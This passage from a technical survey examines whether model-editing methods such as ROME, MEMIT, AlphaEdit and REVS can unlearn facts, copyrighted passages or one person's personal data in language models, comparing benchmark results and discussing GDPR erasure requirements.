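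Recipe A sometimes forgets too much. Rezaei and colleagues used it as a baseline on TOFU's 10% task with two models of similar size. With OLMo-2-7B it forgot too little, leaving an extraction strength of 0.24 on the forget set against 0.07 for the retrained model. With Llama-3.1-8B it forgot too much, and the forget score fell to 0.03. GPT-4o, judging answers by their meaning, accepted only 51% of those about the remaining authors, compared with 92% when the vector was taken from the base model. On MUSE's books, recipe A reduced OLMo's verbatim memorisation from 0.49 to 0.13, slightly below the retrained model's 0.17. Lee and colleagues had seen no change there with ICLM-7B.

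Rezaei and colleagues' own method can add back a retain vector, so its advantage over recipe A does not come only from the reference point. A better comparison is their experiment varying the checkpoint within their own method. They fine-tuned the 1B Llama on TOFU and then on about 20 million tokens of ordinary web text. They then compared subtracting a vector starting from the model before TOFU with subtracting one starting from the model just after it. Both subtractions removed the answers, with extraction strengths of 0.06 and 0.08 on the forget set, and both left 70% of the answers about the remaining authors acceptable. But forget quality, given here as a plain p-value, was 0.70 for the vector from before TOFU and about 10⁻⁹ for the one from after it.

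## What happens when an editing method is given hundreds of deletions or whole passages?

Task-vector negation makes one change to the weights for the whole forget set, while a locate-and-edit method makes a separate correction for each fact. A long list of deletions therefore means many corrections to the same few layers. TOFU's largest task has 400 questions, and MUSE's news articles contain 0.8 million tokens. ROME tends to destroy the model after dozens of edits, and the methods that avoid this often leave part of the forget set in the model. Edits to memorised passages have not been scored on the main copyright benchmarks.

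### Forty deletions can break a model

Li and colleagues tested five editing methods on facts that Llama-2-7B had learned in pretraining. They chose 40 of TOFU's 217 questions about real authors and general facts as the forget set, replaced each answer with a refusal, and used the remaining questions as the retain set. They scored the answers by ROUGE-1 recall, the share of the correct answer's words that appear anywhere in the model's answer. The model scored 0.82 before any edit, so an ideal deletion would bring the score on the forget set close to 0 and leave the score on the retain set near 0.82.

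| Llama-2-7B, 40 deletions | Forget set | Retain set |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| MEMIT | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.08 | 0.69 |
| WISE | 0.28 | 0.76 |
| GRACE | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gradient difference | 0.30 | 0.62 |
| DPO, which here trains the model to refuse | 0.36 | 0.45 |

ROME and MEMIT removed the 40 answers along with nearly everything else. The damage grew with the number of edits. Between 20 and 80 deletions, ROME's score on the retain set fell from 0.27 to 0.01 and MEMIT's fell from 0.21 to 0.

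MEMIT's collapse is surprising, because Meng and colleagues had used it to change up to 10,000 facts in GPT-J. Li and colleagues' set-up may explain part of the difference. To save computation, they estimated C₀, the matrix that protects old facts, from only 1,000 text samples. They report that this did not reduce overall performance, but a rougher estimate could weaken the protection. They also used whole sentences as edit targets, whereas the target is usually a name or a single word.

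GRACE did almost no harm, but it also caused almost no forgetting. When GPT-4 reworded the questions, GRACE's forget score rose from 0.65 to 0.80, nearly the level of the unedited model. WISE's rose from 0.28 to 0.46 and AlphaEdit's from 0.08 to 0.14. AlphaEdit and WISE also handled longer lists of deletions, scoring 0.75 and 0.81 on the retain set after 80 deletions.

These results do not carry over reliably to other models. On Mistral-7B, WISE lowered the forget score to 0.05 but also lowered the retain score to 0.13. On the newer Llama-3.1-8B, AlphaEdit kept a retain score of 0.85 but left the forget score at 0.52, so more than half of the words in the answers it was meant to delete still appeared.

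### How the damage adds up

As the two-number example showed, an edit also moves the output for other keys, by a fraction of its own correction. Tian, He and colleagues (2026), in *AnyEdit++*, prove a limit on the total side effect when one calculation makes many edits. For an edited item with key kⱼ, the error that the other edits cause is bounded by:

error at kⱼ ≤ Σ |δₜ| × |kₜᵀAkⱼ|

The sum runs over every other edit t, where δₜ is the correction that edit t makes and |δₜ| is its length. The matrix A is the inverse of one that summarises ordinary keys, like C⁻¹ in ROME's formula. The term kₜᵀAkⱼ measures how much the two keys overlap and is zero if they are perpendicular in this sense. The same calculation applies to a fact that nobody meant to change, because the layer multiplies its key by the same edited matrix.

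If each edit passes 1% of its correction on to the key of a fact that should be kept, the total can reach 0.4 of a full correction after 40 edits and 4 full corrections after 400. These totals assume the worst case, in which every correction points the same way. Corrections in unrelated directions would mostly cancel, and the typical total after 400 edits would be about 0.01 × √400, or 0.2.

Ordinary edits install different facts, so their corrections should partly cancel. Deletions may be closer to the worst case, because if every edit installs a refusal, or the word "dummy", the corrections all push the output towards the same few words and the leaks add up. This is an inference from the formula, but it would explain why a few dozen deletions can do more harm than thousands of ordinary edits.

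ROME has a further weakness because it edits one fact at a time. Each edit starts from the weights left by the previous one, and the matrix C describes only ordinary text, so nothing protects the earlier edits. MEMIT avoids this by calculating all the corrections together, and AlphaEdit avoids it by preserving earlier edits along with the old facts.

### One refusal for several questions

Query merging, where one edit installs a single refusal for several questions, reduces the number of corrections. Li and colleagues tried it with 80 deletions, then tested each question separately.

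| Questions per edit | Number of edits | ROME, forget set | ROME, retain set | MEMIT, forget set | MEMIT, retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 0.004 | 0.009 | 0.003 | 0.000 |
| 2 | 40 | 0.011 | 0.006 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 4 | 20 | 0.018 | 0.418 | 0.073 | 0.705 |
| 5 | 16 | 0.045 | 0.667 | 0.054 | 0.700 |
| 8 | 10 | 0.139 | 0.678 | 0.308 | 0.789 |
| 10 | 8 | 0.612 | 0.791 | 0.587 | 0.827 |

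Five questions per edit gave the best balance. With ten, the model kept most of the answers it was meant to unlearn. Li and colleagues suggest that a longer prompt is harder for the edit to cover.

Each method's overall score is 1 minus its forget score plus its retain score, so a perfect deletion would score 2. A model that has forgotten nothing and a model that has forgotten everything both score about 1. With 16 merged edits, ROME scores 1.622 and MEMIT 1.646, according to the paper's appendix (the main text gives MEMIT 1.632). On the same 80 deletions without merging, AlphaEdit scores 1.636 and gradient difference 1.596. These gaps are too small to rank the methods from tests on one model and one small set of questions.

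Merging seems to reduce damage to the retain set as well as shorten the list of edits. The retain-set score was 0.207 after 20 unmerged MEMIT edits and 0.705 after 20 merged ones, which covered four times as many questions. This is possibly because a prompt containing several questions produces a more unusual key, which overlaps less with the keys of other facts. Li and colleagues did not test this explanation or try merging on longer lists. TOFU's 400 questions would still need 80 merged edits.

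### Four hundred edits on TOFU

Hossain and Kagal made one edit for every question in TOFU's 10% task, using Llama-2-7B. They tested ROME, WISE and IKE. IKE leaves the weights unchanged and adds examples of the new answers to each prompt. The comparison methods at the bottom of the table use models published by Maini and colleagues.

| Method | Edit target | Forget quality | Model utility | ROUGE, retain set |
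|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | none | 1 | 0.614 | 0.976 |
| ROME | dummy word | 0.121 | 0.153 | 0.089 |
| WISE | dummy word | 4 × 10⁻²¹ | 0.610 | 0.982 |
| WISE | wrong answer | 9 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.603 | 0.982 |
| IKE | wrong answer | 0.249 | 0.473 | 0.290 |
| Gradient difference | none | 1 × 10⁻²⁵ | 0.589 | 0.466 |
| Preference optimisation | refusal | 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 0.538 | 0.773 |

ROME with the dummy word passed the forget-quality test, scoring 0.121 against a threshold of 0.05, and none of the training-based methods came close. But ROME's utility was only a quarter of the retrained model's. The edits took effect on 98.5% of the edited questions, while accuracy on a sample of retain-set questions was 31% by the usual measure for editing methods.

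An edited model can also pass the test without behaving like the retrained one. Forget quality compares only truth ratios, so a model that can no longer tell right answers from wrong ones can match the retrained model on that measure. In free text, the retrained model guesses in full sentences, which overlap with the true answers enough to score 0.408 on the forget set. The edited model scored 0.041, and when Hossain and Kagal asked it about an author's genre, it repeated "dummy" over and over.

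ROME did worse with richer targets. Its edits took effect on fewer than 5% of the questions when the targets were wrong answers, and on 9% when they were avoidant answers. The model's answers included strings of disconnected words, and changing ROME's settings did not help. Hossain and Kagal blame the complexity of the targets and the number of edits.

TOFU's structure probably contributes, because it has twenty questions about each author. If the author is the subject of the edit, these questions share a key, and twenty consecutive edits each assign it a new value. These values are nearly identical when the target is "dummy", so each edit reinforces the last. When the targets are wrong answers, the same key has to produce a genre, a birthplace and a book title in turn, and each edit overwrites the one before it.

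WISE, by contrast, matched the retrained model's utility but kept giving the correct answers, because the software applied the side-memory edits only when scoring a given answer, not when the model wrote its own. Li and colleagues used the same software library, EasyEdit, and their WISE model did change its written answers, so the failure on TOFU probably reflects the software's version or settings more than the method.

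IKE came closest to a useful result, but it changes only the prompt, so anyone who runs the model without the added examples gets the original answers.

### A thousand facts

Lin and colleagues tested the longest list of deletions, comparing their own method, ZeroUnlearn, with earlier editors on 1,000 facts in the three-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. For one-sentence facts about people and places, the average probability that the model gave to the original answer was 22.1% before editing. It fell to 1.4% with AlphaEdit and 13.8% with MEMIT, but barely changed with ROME, at 21.9%.

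None of the three editors destroyed the model, and its perplexity on ordinary text barely changed. For ROME this is easy to explain, because the edited model had hardly forgotten anything. That lack of forgetting is odd, because ROME's formula forces the layer to return the new value exactly, and ROME removed the answers in Li and colleagues' test. The two groups may have run ROME differently, for example by installing different targets.

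AlphaEdit, which reached 1.4% on the original wording, was less successful on reworded versions of the same facts, where the probability of the original answer fell only from 19.6% to 10.2%. On a second dataset made of questions, it fell from 33.8% to 27.7%. Accuracy on neighbouring facts in the first dataset dropped from 20.6% to 15.7%. A gradient-based variant of ZeroUnlearn reached 0% on the first dataset and 5.1% on the rewordings, but it reduced accuracy on neighbouring facts further, to 12.4%.

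Editing is also slower at this scale than one would expect from its formulas. ZeroUnlearn took about two and a half minutes for 10 facts and more than three hours for 1,000. Solving the equations took very little of that time. Most of it went into extracting keys and values and editing the layers one by one, steps that are also part of ROME and MEMIT.

### Facts from pretraining and facts from fine-tuning

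Li and colleagues found that editing methods do better relative to training-based methods when the facts come from pretraining. For fine-tuned facts, they used PISTOL, a dataset of 400 questions about invented sales and employment contracts. They trained Llama-2-7B until it answered them all correctly and then deleted 20. The table uses their combined score, where 2 is perfect and 1 means no useful forgetting.

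| Llama-2-7B | Pretrained facts, 40 deletions | Fine-tuned contracts, 20 deletions |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 1.61 | 1.20 |
| WISE | 1.48 | 1.26 |
| Gradient difference | 1.32 | 1.55 |
| DPO | 1.09 | 1.68 |

They suggest that a model stores pretrained and fine-tuned knowledge differently, and that editing methods work better on pretrained knowledge because they were designed to change it. If so, TOFU and MUSE may underrate these methods, since both benchmarks add the unwanted data by fine-tuning, while a real request is more likely to concern something from pretraining.

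The two tests also differ in that the retained contracts closely resemble the deleted ones, whereas questions about authors and world facts have less in common. Tian and colleagues' bound implies more interference when keys are similar. Another result supports this explanation. When Li and colleagues deleted 40 contracts instead of 20, AlphaEdit's score on the remaining contracts fell to 0.01, but the model still scored 0.73 on general facts. AlphaEdit had protected only knowledge like that in its Wikipedia sample. On Mistral-7B, this protection failed entirely, and both scores fell to 0.02.

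The advantage on pretrained facts also varies by model. On Mistral, gradient difference scored 1.52, against 1.40 for AlphaEdit and 1.08 for WISE. On Llama-3.1-8B, AlphaEdit led with 1.33, while gradient difference scored 0.97 because the model had forgotten nothing.

### Copyright benchmarks leave edits out

The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes editing methods as widely adopted baselines for unlearning, but they are missing from tests on copyrighted text. MUSE's eight methods include task-vector negation but no editing method, and three other tests that cover books, news or fiction also leave editing methods out.

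*Evaluating Copyright Takedown Methods for Language Models* (Wei, Shi and colleagues, 2024) introduced CoTaEval, which uses CNN articles and book chapters. It compared instructions in the system prompt, random noise in word choice, two filters that steer the model away from listed texts, and four training-based unlearning methods. In *LUME*, Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues had a language model write 393 short stories so that the text to be forgotten could not appear elsewhere in the training data. They tested gradient ascent, gradient difference, NPO and a variant of gradient ascent that limits changes on the retain set.

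A public contest with 24 teams and more than 100 submissions also used LUME's data. *SemEval-2025 Task 4* (Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues, 2025) lists the teams' main techniques, and none is a locate-and-edit formula. One team, SHA256, used only the locating step. It picked the model's first five layers using causal mediation analysis, the family of methods that includes causal tracing, and then trained them with a version of gradient difference. On the seven-billion-parameter model it scored 0.711 overall, slightly above the winner's 0.706, but the organisers disqualified it because its accuracy on a general knowledge test fell to 0.275, below the contest's minimum of 0.371.

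CoTaEval also shows why an edit may be the wrong tool for copyright. Copyright does not protect facts, so Wei and colleagues want a model to stop reproducing an article's wording but still answer questions about its facts. An edit that turns "Steve Jobs founded Apple" into a refusal removes the fact and may leave the article's wording intact.

### Why a passage is not a fact

ROME needs a subject, a relation and an object. The opening of a novel has no single subject, and its "object" is everything that follows. To recite the passage, the model must predict each token from all the tokens before it, so a 200-token passage involves about 200 separate associations. Each of these depends on a particular run of preceding words, whereas the subject's name in a fact leads to the same answer in many different sentences.

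Editing one association may interrupt the model's recitation of a passage without removing the text. If a developer edits the model to refuse when given the first sentence of a chapter, a user who starts from the third sentence supplies a different key, and the model may continue from there. MUSE prompts the model with the opening of each passage, so editing only those openings might produce a good score. LUME would be more likely to expose the weakness because its test starts from a random point in the second half of each document.

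Unlearning MUSE's Harry Potter set would also take 11,000 edits if a developer placed one every 100 tokens across its 1.1 million tokens. That is more than the largest batch Meng and colleagues tried. Their batch consisted of separate facts, whose keys are probably much less similar than those of neighbouring sentences in one novel.

### Editing long text in pieces

Editing methods also have trouble installing long text. *AnyEdit* (Jiang, Fang et al., 2025) found that leading editors, including AlphaEdit, struggle with targets of more than about 100 tokens, a limit the paper calls the "efficacy barrier". ROME and MEMIT change the hidden state of one token in the prompt, and that single change has to make the whole new text more probable than any alternative. In the paper's tests of MEMIT on Llama-3-8B, edits worked poorly when the new text was improbable to begin with, as with code or mathematics,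 and the influence of the change faded as the text got longer.

The chance of reproducing a target text exactly falls quickly as the text gets longer. If an edit makes each token 99% probable, the model has about a 90% chance of writing 10 tokens correctly, a 37% chance of writing 100 and a 1% chance of writing 458, the length of the longest text tested.

AnyEdit divides the new text into chunks and makes one edit for each. For a 120-token text in three chunks, it first changes the hidden state at the end of the prompt so that the model produces the first chunk. It then adds that chunk to the prompt and changes the state at the chunk's last token to produce the second, and does the same for the third. Finally, it adjusts the weights to fit all three changes at once, using the same kind of least-squares calculation as MEMIT. The method is based on the chain rule for mutual information, under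 which the information a prompt carries about a long text equals the sum of what it carries about each chunk, given the chunks before it. Jiang and colleagues report an average improvement of 21.5% in editing accuracy over other methods, with similar compute.

Fixed-length chunks can split a sentence or a function definition, which makes the keys on either side of the split very similar. AnyEdit++ instead starts a new chunk at the tokens to which the model gave the lowest probability. Tian and colleagues found that this lowered the average similarity in meaning between chunks of the same text from 0.594 with fixed windows to 0.509. Their bound implies that this should reduce interference among the edits, though the chunks are still quite similar.

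Neither paper tests deletion, and the barrier they address is not the main obstacle to it. An edit can easily install a refusal, which is only a few tokens long, but deletion requires blocking every point from which the model could resume the old text. AnyEdit's chunk boundaries could serve as those points, but a single novel would then have thousands of similar keys, all with the same refusal as their target. AnyEdit would also allow a developer to replace each passage with a paraphrase, which might suit CoTaEval's aim of keeping the facts while losing the wording. However, the paraphrases would be as long as the book, and the model would have to learn all of them through edits to a few layers.

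## Why are edits attractive for removing one person's data?

Unlike a request to remove a novel, a request from one person to remove their data covers a handful of short facts, all about that person. ROME and MEMIT need a subject for every edit, and here that subject is the person.

### The case for editing

Researchers who favour editing for privacy want a method that suits small removal requests. Venditti, Ruzzetti and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Data Privacy in Large Language Models through Private Association Editing*, aimed to change a small batch of private facts without further training or additional data. Most training-based methods need a retain set, which a developer would have to choose for each request. MEMIT instead uses C₀, a summary of ordinary keys that the developer calculates once from public text and reuses for every request.

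Small batches also do less damage. Lin and colleagues varied the number of facts that ZeroUnlearn removed from the three-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. With 10 facts removed, the model's accuracy on neighbouring facts was 20.6%, about the same as before editing. It fell to 14.9% with 50 facts and 12.2% with 1,000. The 10 deletions still worked, as the original answers had an average probability of only 1%, or 7% with reworded prompts.

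Editing has modest hardware requirements. ZeroUnlearn used 15 to 17 gigabytes of memory on that model. For models with eight billion parameters, *Consistency-Aware Editing for Entity-level Unlearning in Language Models* (Han, Gutiérrez-Basulto and colleagues, 2026) lists one 40-gigabyte graphics processor for editing and two 80-gigabyte processors for full fine-tuning. Elsewhere, the paper mentions using two 40-gigabyte processors for editing. This is an advantage over methods that train the whole model for a long time, but not over task-vector negation, which took Cai and colleagues less than a minute on TOFU's smallest task, though with a smaller model.

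An edit is also easy to record. ROME's rank-one change to a feed-forward matrix in Llama-3-8B takes 18,432 numbers to store, while the full matrix has 58.7 million. A developer could file those numbers with the date of the request as proof of what it did, and use them to reverse the edit if it was a mistake.

A developer that keeps a full record of an edit, including the weight change and the prompts, keeps some of the data it agreed to erase. Anyone who has the record can subtract the change from the edited weights and get the old model back, along with the deleted fact. The prompts also contain the person's name and often the fact itself.

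### Removing e-mail addresses and identity numbers

E-mail addresses, phone numbers and identity numbers are the simplest private data to specify, because the developer knows exactly which characters should not appear. Ashuach, Tutek and Belinkov (2024) designed REVS (Rank Editing in the Vocabulary Space) for this kind of data. It makes the unwanted tokens less likely without specifying a replacement answer.

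A language model's last step multiplies the final hidden state by a matrix, U, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. REVS applies U to the output of each feed-forward layer, which shows how that layer ranks the tokens. If the unwanted token ranks high in a layer, REVS edits the layer in three steps:

1. It looks for columns of W, the layer's second matrix, that the prompt activates strongly and that promote the unwanted token.
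2. It multiplies each of these columns by U to get token scores, then sets the unwanted token's score to a low value.
3. It converts the scores back into a column using an approximate inverse of U, and repeats the adjustment until the token ranks low enough.

In Llama-3-8B, low enough means about 105,000th out of 128,256 tokens. For e-mail addresses, REVS changes at most 45 columns per layer.

REVS removes only the two rarest tokens of each e-mail address or number, since an attacker needs the complete sequence. This works well for random digits. An e-mail address may be easier to reconstruct, because an attacker who knows the person's name can easily guess a missing piece of the surname.

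Ashuach and colleagues searched 15,000 sentences from the Pile, a public collection of training text, for addresses that GPT-J or Llama-3-8B could recite. They found 288 e-mail addresses for GPT-J, and 205 e-mail and 203 web addresses for Llama-3-8B. They also fine-tuned both models on 200 sentences containing invented US social security numbers. In each test they removed some of the memorised items and checked whether the model could still recite the others. They compared REVS with a version of MEMIT they had altered to lower the probability of the same tokens.

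The forgetting score in the table is 100 if at least one of the two tokens is no longer among the model's 100 most probable choices. The overall score is the harmonic mean of forgetting and retention. For social security numbers, the mean also includes forgetting on prompts that the edit did not use.

| | Forgetting, MEMIT | Forgetting, REVS | Other items kept, MEMIT | Other items kept, REVS | Overall, MEMIT | Overall, REVS |
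|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, social security numbers | 30.7 | 98.9 | 22.7 | 82.2 | 24.7 | 89.6 |
| Llama-3-8B, e-mail addresses | 63.6 | 59.7 | 24.8 | 65.7 | 35.4 | 62.4 |
| Llama-3-8B, web addresses | 34.4 | 78.2 | 12.0 | 30.9 | 17.5 | 44.3 |
| GPT-J, social security numbers | 98.5 | 99.95 | 84.2 | 70.3 | 78.1 | 81.5 |
| GPT-J, e-mail addresses | 88.2 | 97.2 | 58.1 | 69.0 | 70.1 | 80.7 |

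REVS did far better than MEMIT on Llama-3-8B but only somewhat better on GPT-J, where MEMIT kept more of the other social security numbers. This may be because Meng and colleagues chose MEMIT's layers by tracing facts in GPT-J.

Neither method was precise. After REVS removed 50 e-mail addresses from Llama-3-8B, the model could no longer recite about a third of the others. Its score on a general knowledge test hardly changed (from 62.2 to 61.8), so a developer who checked only that test would miss the damage.

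After the edit, the model sometimes wrote a generic placeholder and sometimes a plausible but different address. That address could belong to somebody else, and readers might then write to the wrong person.

DEPN (Wu and colleagues, 2023) also looks for the neurons that contribute most to private text, but it sets them to zero. Ashuach and colleagues report that REVS performs much better than simple zeroing. This makes sense because zeroing a neuron removes everything it contributes, while REVS tries to change its effect on one token. But Ashuach and colleagues did not include DEPN among their six comparison methods, so their results do not show whether DEPN is better than MEMIT.

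### Does the model remember the person or the passage?

Venditti and colleagues developed private association editing (PAE), which replaces a private detail with an anonymous one of the same kind. Each edit starts from a card containing the person's name, the private detail, its replacement and a prompt such as "The mail address of [name] is". PAE then calculates MEMIT's change to the weights and shrinks it by a factor of:

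|v| / (|v* − v| + |v|)

Here v is the layer's old value, v* is the new one, and the bars denote length. If the correction v* − v is as long as the old value, the factor is one half. The factor is meant to keep the new values similar in size to the old ones, so that the edit disturbs the model less.

They tested PAE on GPT-J, whose training data included about half a million e-mails from the energy company Enron. They tried to extract addresses by giving the model either the 50, 100 or 200 tokens that came before an address in the training data, or only a short sentence with the person's name. The table shows how many correct addresses the model produced from about 3,200 prompts of each kind.

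| Prompt | Before editing | MEMIT | PAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous 50 tokens | 353 | 203 | 173 |
| Previous 100 tokens | 476 | 301 | 256 |
| Previous 200 tokens | 537 | 368 | 325 |
| Name only, most successful of four wordings | 68 | 48 | 46 |

With the longest prompts, PAE reduced the number of leaked addresses by 39% and MEMIT by 31%. Venditti and colleagues state that PAE anonymised 60.52% of the addresses in this test, but this is the share that still leaked (325 of 537). The model's accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage stayed at about 60% with both methods, but fell to zero with a version of ROME that made the edits one at a time.

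These results weaken the argument that editing suits a removal request because the request names a person. The model gave far more addresses when prompted with the surrounding text than with only a name. An edit based on the name most directly changes how the model responds to the name, and most of the addresses remained available through the surrounding text.

*Private Memorization Editing* (2025) concludes that models tend to memorise personal data as text rather than associate it with a person's identity. Its method therefore edits the memorised passage instead of the link between a name and a personal detail. The paper reports that this hid several types of personal data in three models of different sizes while preserving their general abilities. But a name alone is not enough to make the edit, because the developer must first find the passage in the training data or get the model to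 reproduce it.

### Forgetting everything about one person

Many people would want a model to know nothing about them, not just to forget their address. Han and colleagues call this broader goal entity-level unlearning. They argue that existing editing methods handle it badly because each prompt about the person leads to a separate edit, and these edits may conflict.

Suppose the search for a refusal produces the correction (−2, 1) for a question about a woman's birthplace and (1, 2) for one about her employer. Both questions share her key, so if MEMIT did not also protect old facts, it would apply the average correction, (−0.5, 1.5). Neither search produced this average, so it may not lead to a refusal on either question.

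Consistency-aware editing (CAE) makes the hidden-state changes for different prompts similar before it combines them. It turns facts about the person from Wikidata, a public database, into prompts and has a language model paraphrase them. It discards prompts whose keys add little to the others. For each remaining prompt, it searches for a change to the hidden state that makes the model answer "unknown", with a penalty for moving away from the average result for the earlier prompts. Finally, it uses MEMIT's formula to fit the weights to all the changes.

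Han and colleagues tested CAE on RWKU, a benchmark of questions about famous people. They removed 100 people from Llama-3-8B, starting from the original model each time. The table gives average scores on questions about the person and on questions about closely related facts, which the model should still answer.

| Llama-3-8B | Questions about the person | Questions about related facts |
|---|---|---|
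| Unedited model | 79.6 | 90.7 |
| AlphaEdit | 58.1 | 84.1 |
| MEMIT | 26.6 | 76.4 |
| CAE | 15.9 | 72.2 |
| NPO, training all the weights | 26.2 | 72.6 |
| Instructions in the prompt | 12.8 | 55.7 |

The model forgot more with CAE than with MEMIT, but it also lost more of the related knowledge. CAE did less damage to related facts than some of the other methods but not all of them, although Han and colleagues describe it as minimising that damage. The model's score on general knowledge was almost unchanged after CAE.

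Famous people may not be a good model for most deletion requests, since private individuals appear in far fewer texts. TOFU's invented authors are closer to private individuals in this respect. On a Llama-2-7B model fine-tuned on TOFU, CAE lowered the average probability of the correct answer from 99% to 15%, and MEMIT lowered it to 41%. CAE used 20 examples for each author.

Requests from several people can interfere with one another. When Han and colleagues removed five people from the same model in succession, the earlier deletions lasted, but scores also fell on questions about people who had not yet been removed. After Bruce Lee was removed, the score on questions about Jackie Chan fell from 0.79 to 0.57, and after Jackie Chan was removed, the score for the next person on the list fell from 0.76 to 0.26. If this happened in practice, one person's request could make the model less accurate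 about someone who had asked for nothing.

ZeroUnlearn worked less well on real people than on isolated facts. When Lin and colleagues used it to remove 50 one-sentence facts from Qwen-3, a four-billion-parameter model, the average probability of the original answers fell from 14.4% to 0%. MEMIT lowered it to 0.8%, so ZeroUnlearn had little room to improve. For facts phrased as questions, ZeroUnlearn lowered the probability from 30.6% to 25.4%, and MEMIT lowered it to 29.0%.

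ZeroUnlearn and MEMIT both had little effect on Llama 3.2's knowledge of RWKU's famous people. On the easiest of three sets of questions, the probability of the original answers fell from 39.7% to 35.7% with ZeroUnlearn and to 38.0% with MEMIT. Han and colleagues, however, got a large effect from MEMIT on the same benchmark. The two groups used different models and measures, and Han and colleagues wrote dozens of prompts for each person, which may explain much of the difference.

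### A request worked through

Suppose Marit Oskendal, a fictional dental technician, asks a developer to remove ten facts about her: her date of birth, birthplace, home address, phone number, email address, employer, partner, school, a medical diagnosis and a past bankruptcy.

The developer needs prompts for each fact. Han and colleagues found that about 70 prompts were enough for one person, though they describe these as covering ten aspects of the person's life in five wordings each, which makes 50. For Oskendal, the prompts about her employer might include "Marit Oskendal works for" and "Where does Marit Oskendal work?"

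Those prompts all use her full name. Other prompts could still lead to the same facts:

| Route | Example | Why the edit may miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Nickname | "Where does Mika from the dental lab live?" | The nickname gives the layer a different key. |
| Employer | "Who is the senior technician at Brannvik Dental Laboratory?" | The laboratory is now the subject. |
| Reversed question | "Whose phone number is this?" | ROME and MEMIT change a fact in one direction only. |
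| Surrounding text | The first lines of an old e-mail that ends with her signature | The model may be reciting the passage. |

Han and colleagues' results for different types of question suggest how much difference this makes. The table shows their scores for Llama-3.1-8B, where a lower score means the model revealed less.

| Type of question | Unedited | MEMIT | CAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 0.725 | 0.163 | 0.098 |
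| Reworded with synonyms, sometimes without the person's name | 0.856 | 0.394 | 0.234 |
| Reversed question | 0.935 | 0.491 | 0.259 |
| Question in another language | 0.567 | 0.343 | 0.214 |
| Multiple choice | 0.811 | 0.540 | 0.277 |

After MEMIT's edits, the model scored three times as high on reversed questions as on plain ones. CAE reduced the leaks but did not eliminate this difference. Part of the difference existed before editing, since the unedited model also did better on reversed questions.

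The developer could write more prompts. Repeating all 50 with her nickname makes 100. Reversing five of the facts (her home address, phone number, e-mail address, employer and partner) in five wordings each makes 125, and adding a second language makes 250. At the speed Lin and colleagues measured for 1,000 facts on Llama 3.2, 250 edits would still take just under an hour.

Reversed prompts cause a different problem, because each one has a new subject. An edit that makes the model refuse to name the senior technician at Brannvik Dental Laboratory changes the key for the laboratory. It might also make the model refuse questions about the laboratory's opening hours or other staff, even though the laboratory did not ask for this.

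It is harder to know which edits to write. REVS and PAE need the exact address or number to remove. An edit that installs a refusal needs the question but not the answer, yet someone would have to know or suspect that Oskendal had gone bankrupt to write a prompt about it. CAE gets its facts from Wikidata, which is unlikely to have an entry for a dental technician. Han and colleagues also got good results with 70 ChatGPT-written prompts per person, but those people were on the benchmark's list of celebrities, and ChatGPT already knew about them.

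The developer could ask Oskendal to list the facts, but that means collecting sensitive details in order to delete them, and she may not know what the model has learned about her. Or it could ask the model the same standard questions about everyone who makes a request, covering birth, family, work, health, money and contact details. This would require less disclosure but would miss anything unusual. It would also mean editing many facts the model never knew, and every unnecessary edit adds to the damage.

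### What European law requires

Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data-protection law, gives people the right to have an organisation erase their personal data "without undue delay" in certain circumstances, such as when the organisation no longer needs the data, the person has withdrawn consent, or the organisation processed the data unlawfully. There are exceptions, including for freedom of expression and legal claims. Under Article 12, the organisation normally has one month to respond, which it can extend by two months for complex requests. An edit that takes minutes fits this deadline much better than retraining.

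Article 17 does not say what counts as erasing data from a model's weights. On a related question, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, concluded in its Opinion 28/2024 (December 2024) that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that anyone could extract the data from it or obtain the data through queries, taking into account all the means people are reasonably likely to use.

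This test concerns whether data-protection law applies to a model, not whether a developer has complied with an erasure request. But if a regulator applied the same reasoning to an edit, a refusal to answer "Where does Marit Oskendal work?" would not be enough. The developer would also have to consider nicknames, reversed questions and the text of old e-mails, as well as attacks on the weights if the model can be downloaded.

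Another passage of the opinion is more favourable to unlearning. It lists measures that could help developers justify their use of personal data, including a way for people to report that a model reproduces their data and show how to reproduce the problem. The developer could then assess and apply unlearning techniques. Such a report would give the developer the prompt and the unwanted output, which is most of what an edit needs. However, the Board does not name any editing method or state that unlearning satisfies Article 17.

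In guidance from February 2025, the French regulator, CNIL, treats retraining as a way to comply with requests that concern a model, and allows other measures, such as output filters, when retraining would be disproportionate. Output filters leave the weights unchanged, so at least one regulator is willing to consider measures that suppress data without removing it. But no data-protection authority appears to have accepted an edit as erasure.

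## Does an edit delete the fact or hide it?

In most tests, the edit hid the fact rather than deleting it. After a ROME or MEMIT edit, the model usually stops giving the old answer to the edited prompt. But researchers have recovered the old answer from the model's internal states, by rephrasing the prompt, and by tokenizing the same prompt differently. Whether this counts as a failure depends on what the deletion was meant to achieve.

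### Silence, irrecoverability and equivalence

Deletion has three possible standards. Silence means the model no longer gives the fact in response to ordinary prompts. Irrecoverability means nobody can extract the fact, even with access to the weights and internal states. Equivalence means the model behaves like the retrained model.

A model can be equivalent to a retrained model without being silent about a fact such as a birthplace, because the retrained model may still guess it correctly. A model ruined by forty edits may be silent about everything, but it is nothing like the retrained model. The table matches each purpose with the standard it seems to need, though these matches are judgements, not legal rules.

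| Purpose | Standard | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting an outdated fact | Silence | The user sees only the new answer. |
| Copyrighted text in a model that users reach through a website | Silence, from any starting point in the text | The harm lies in the copies that the model produces. |
| Copyrighted text in a downloadable model | Irrecoverability | Anyone can run the model without the developer's safeguards. |
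| Personal data | Irrecoverability, plus equivalence if the request should stay private | A determined stranger can do the harm, and a visible gap can reveal the request. |
| Hazardous knowledge | Irrecoverability | A retrained model may still work out the answer, so equivalence may be too weak. |

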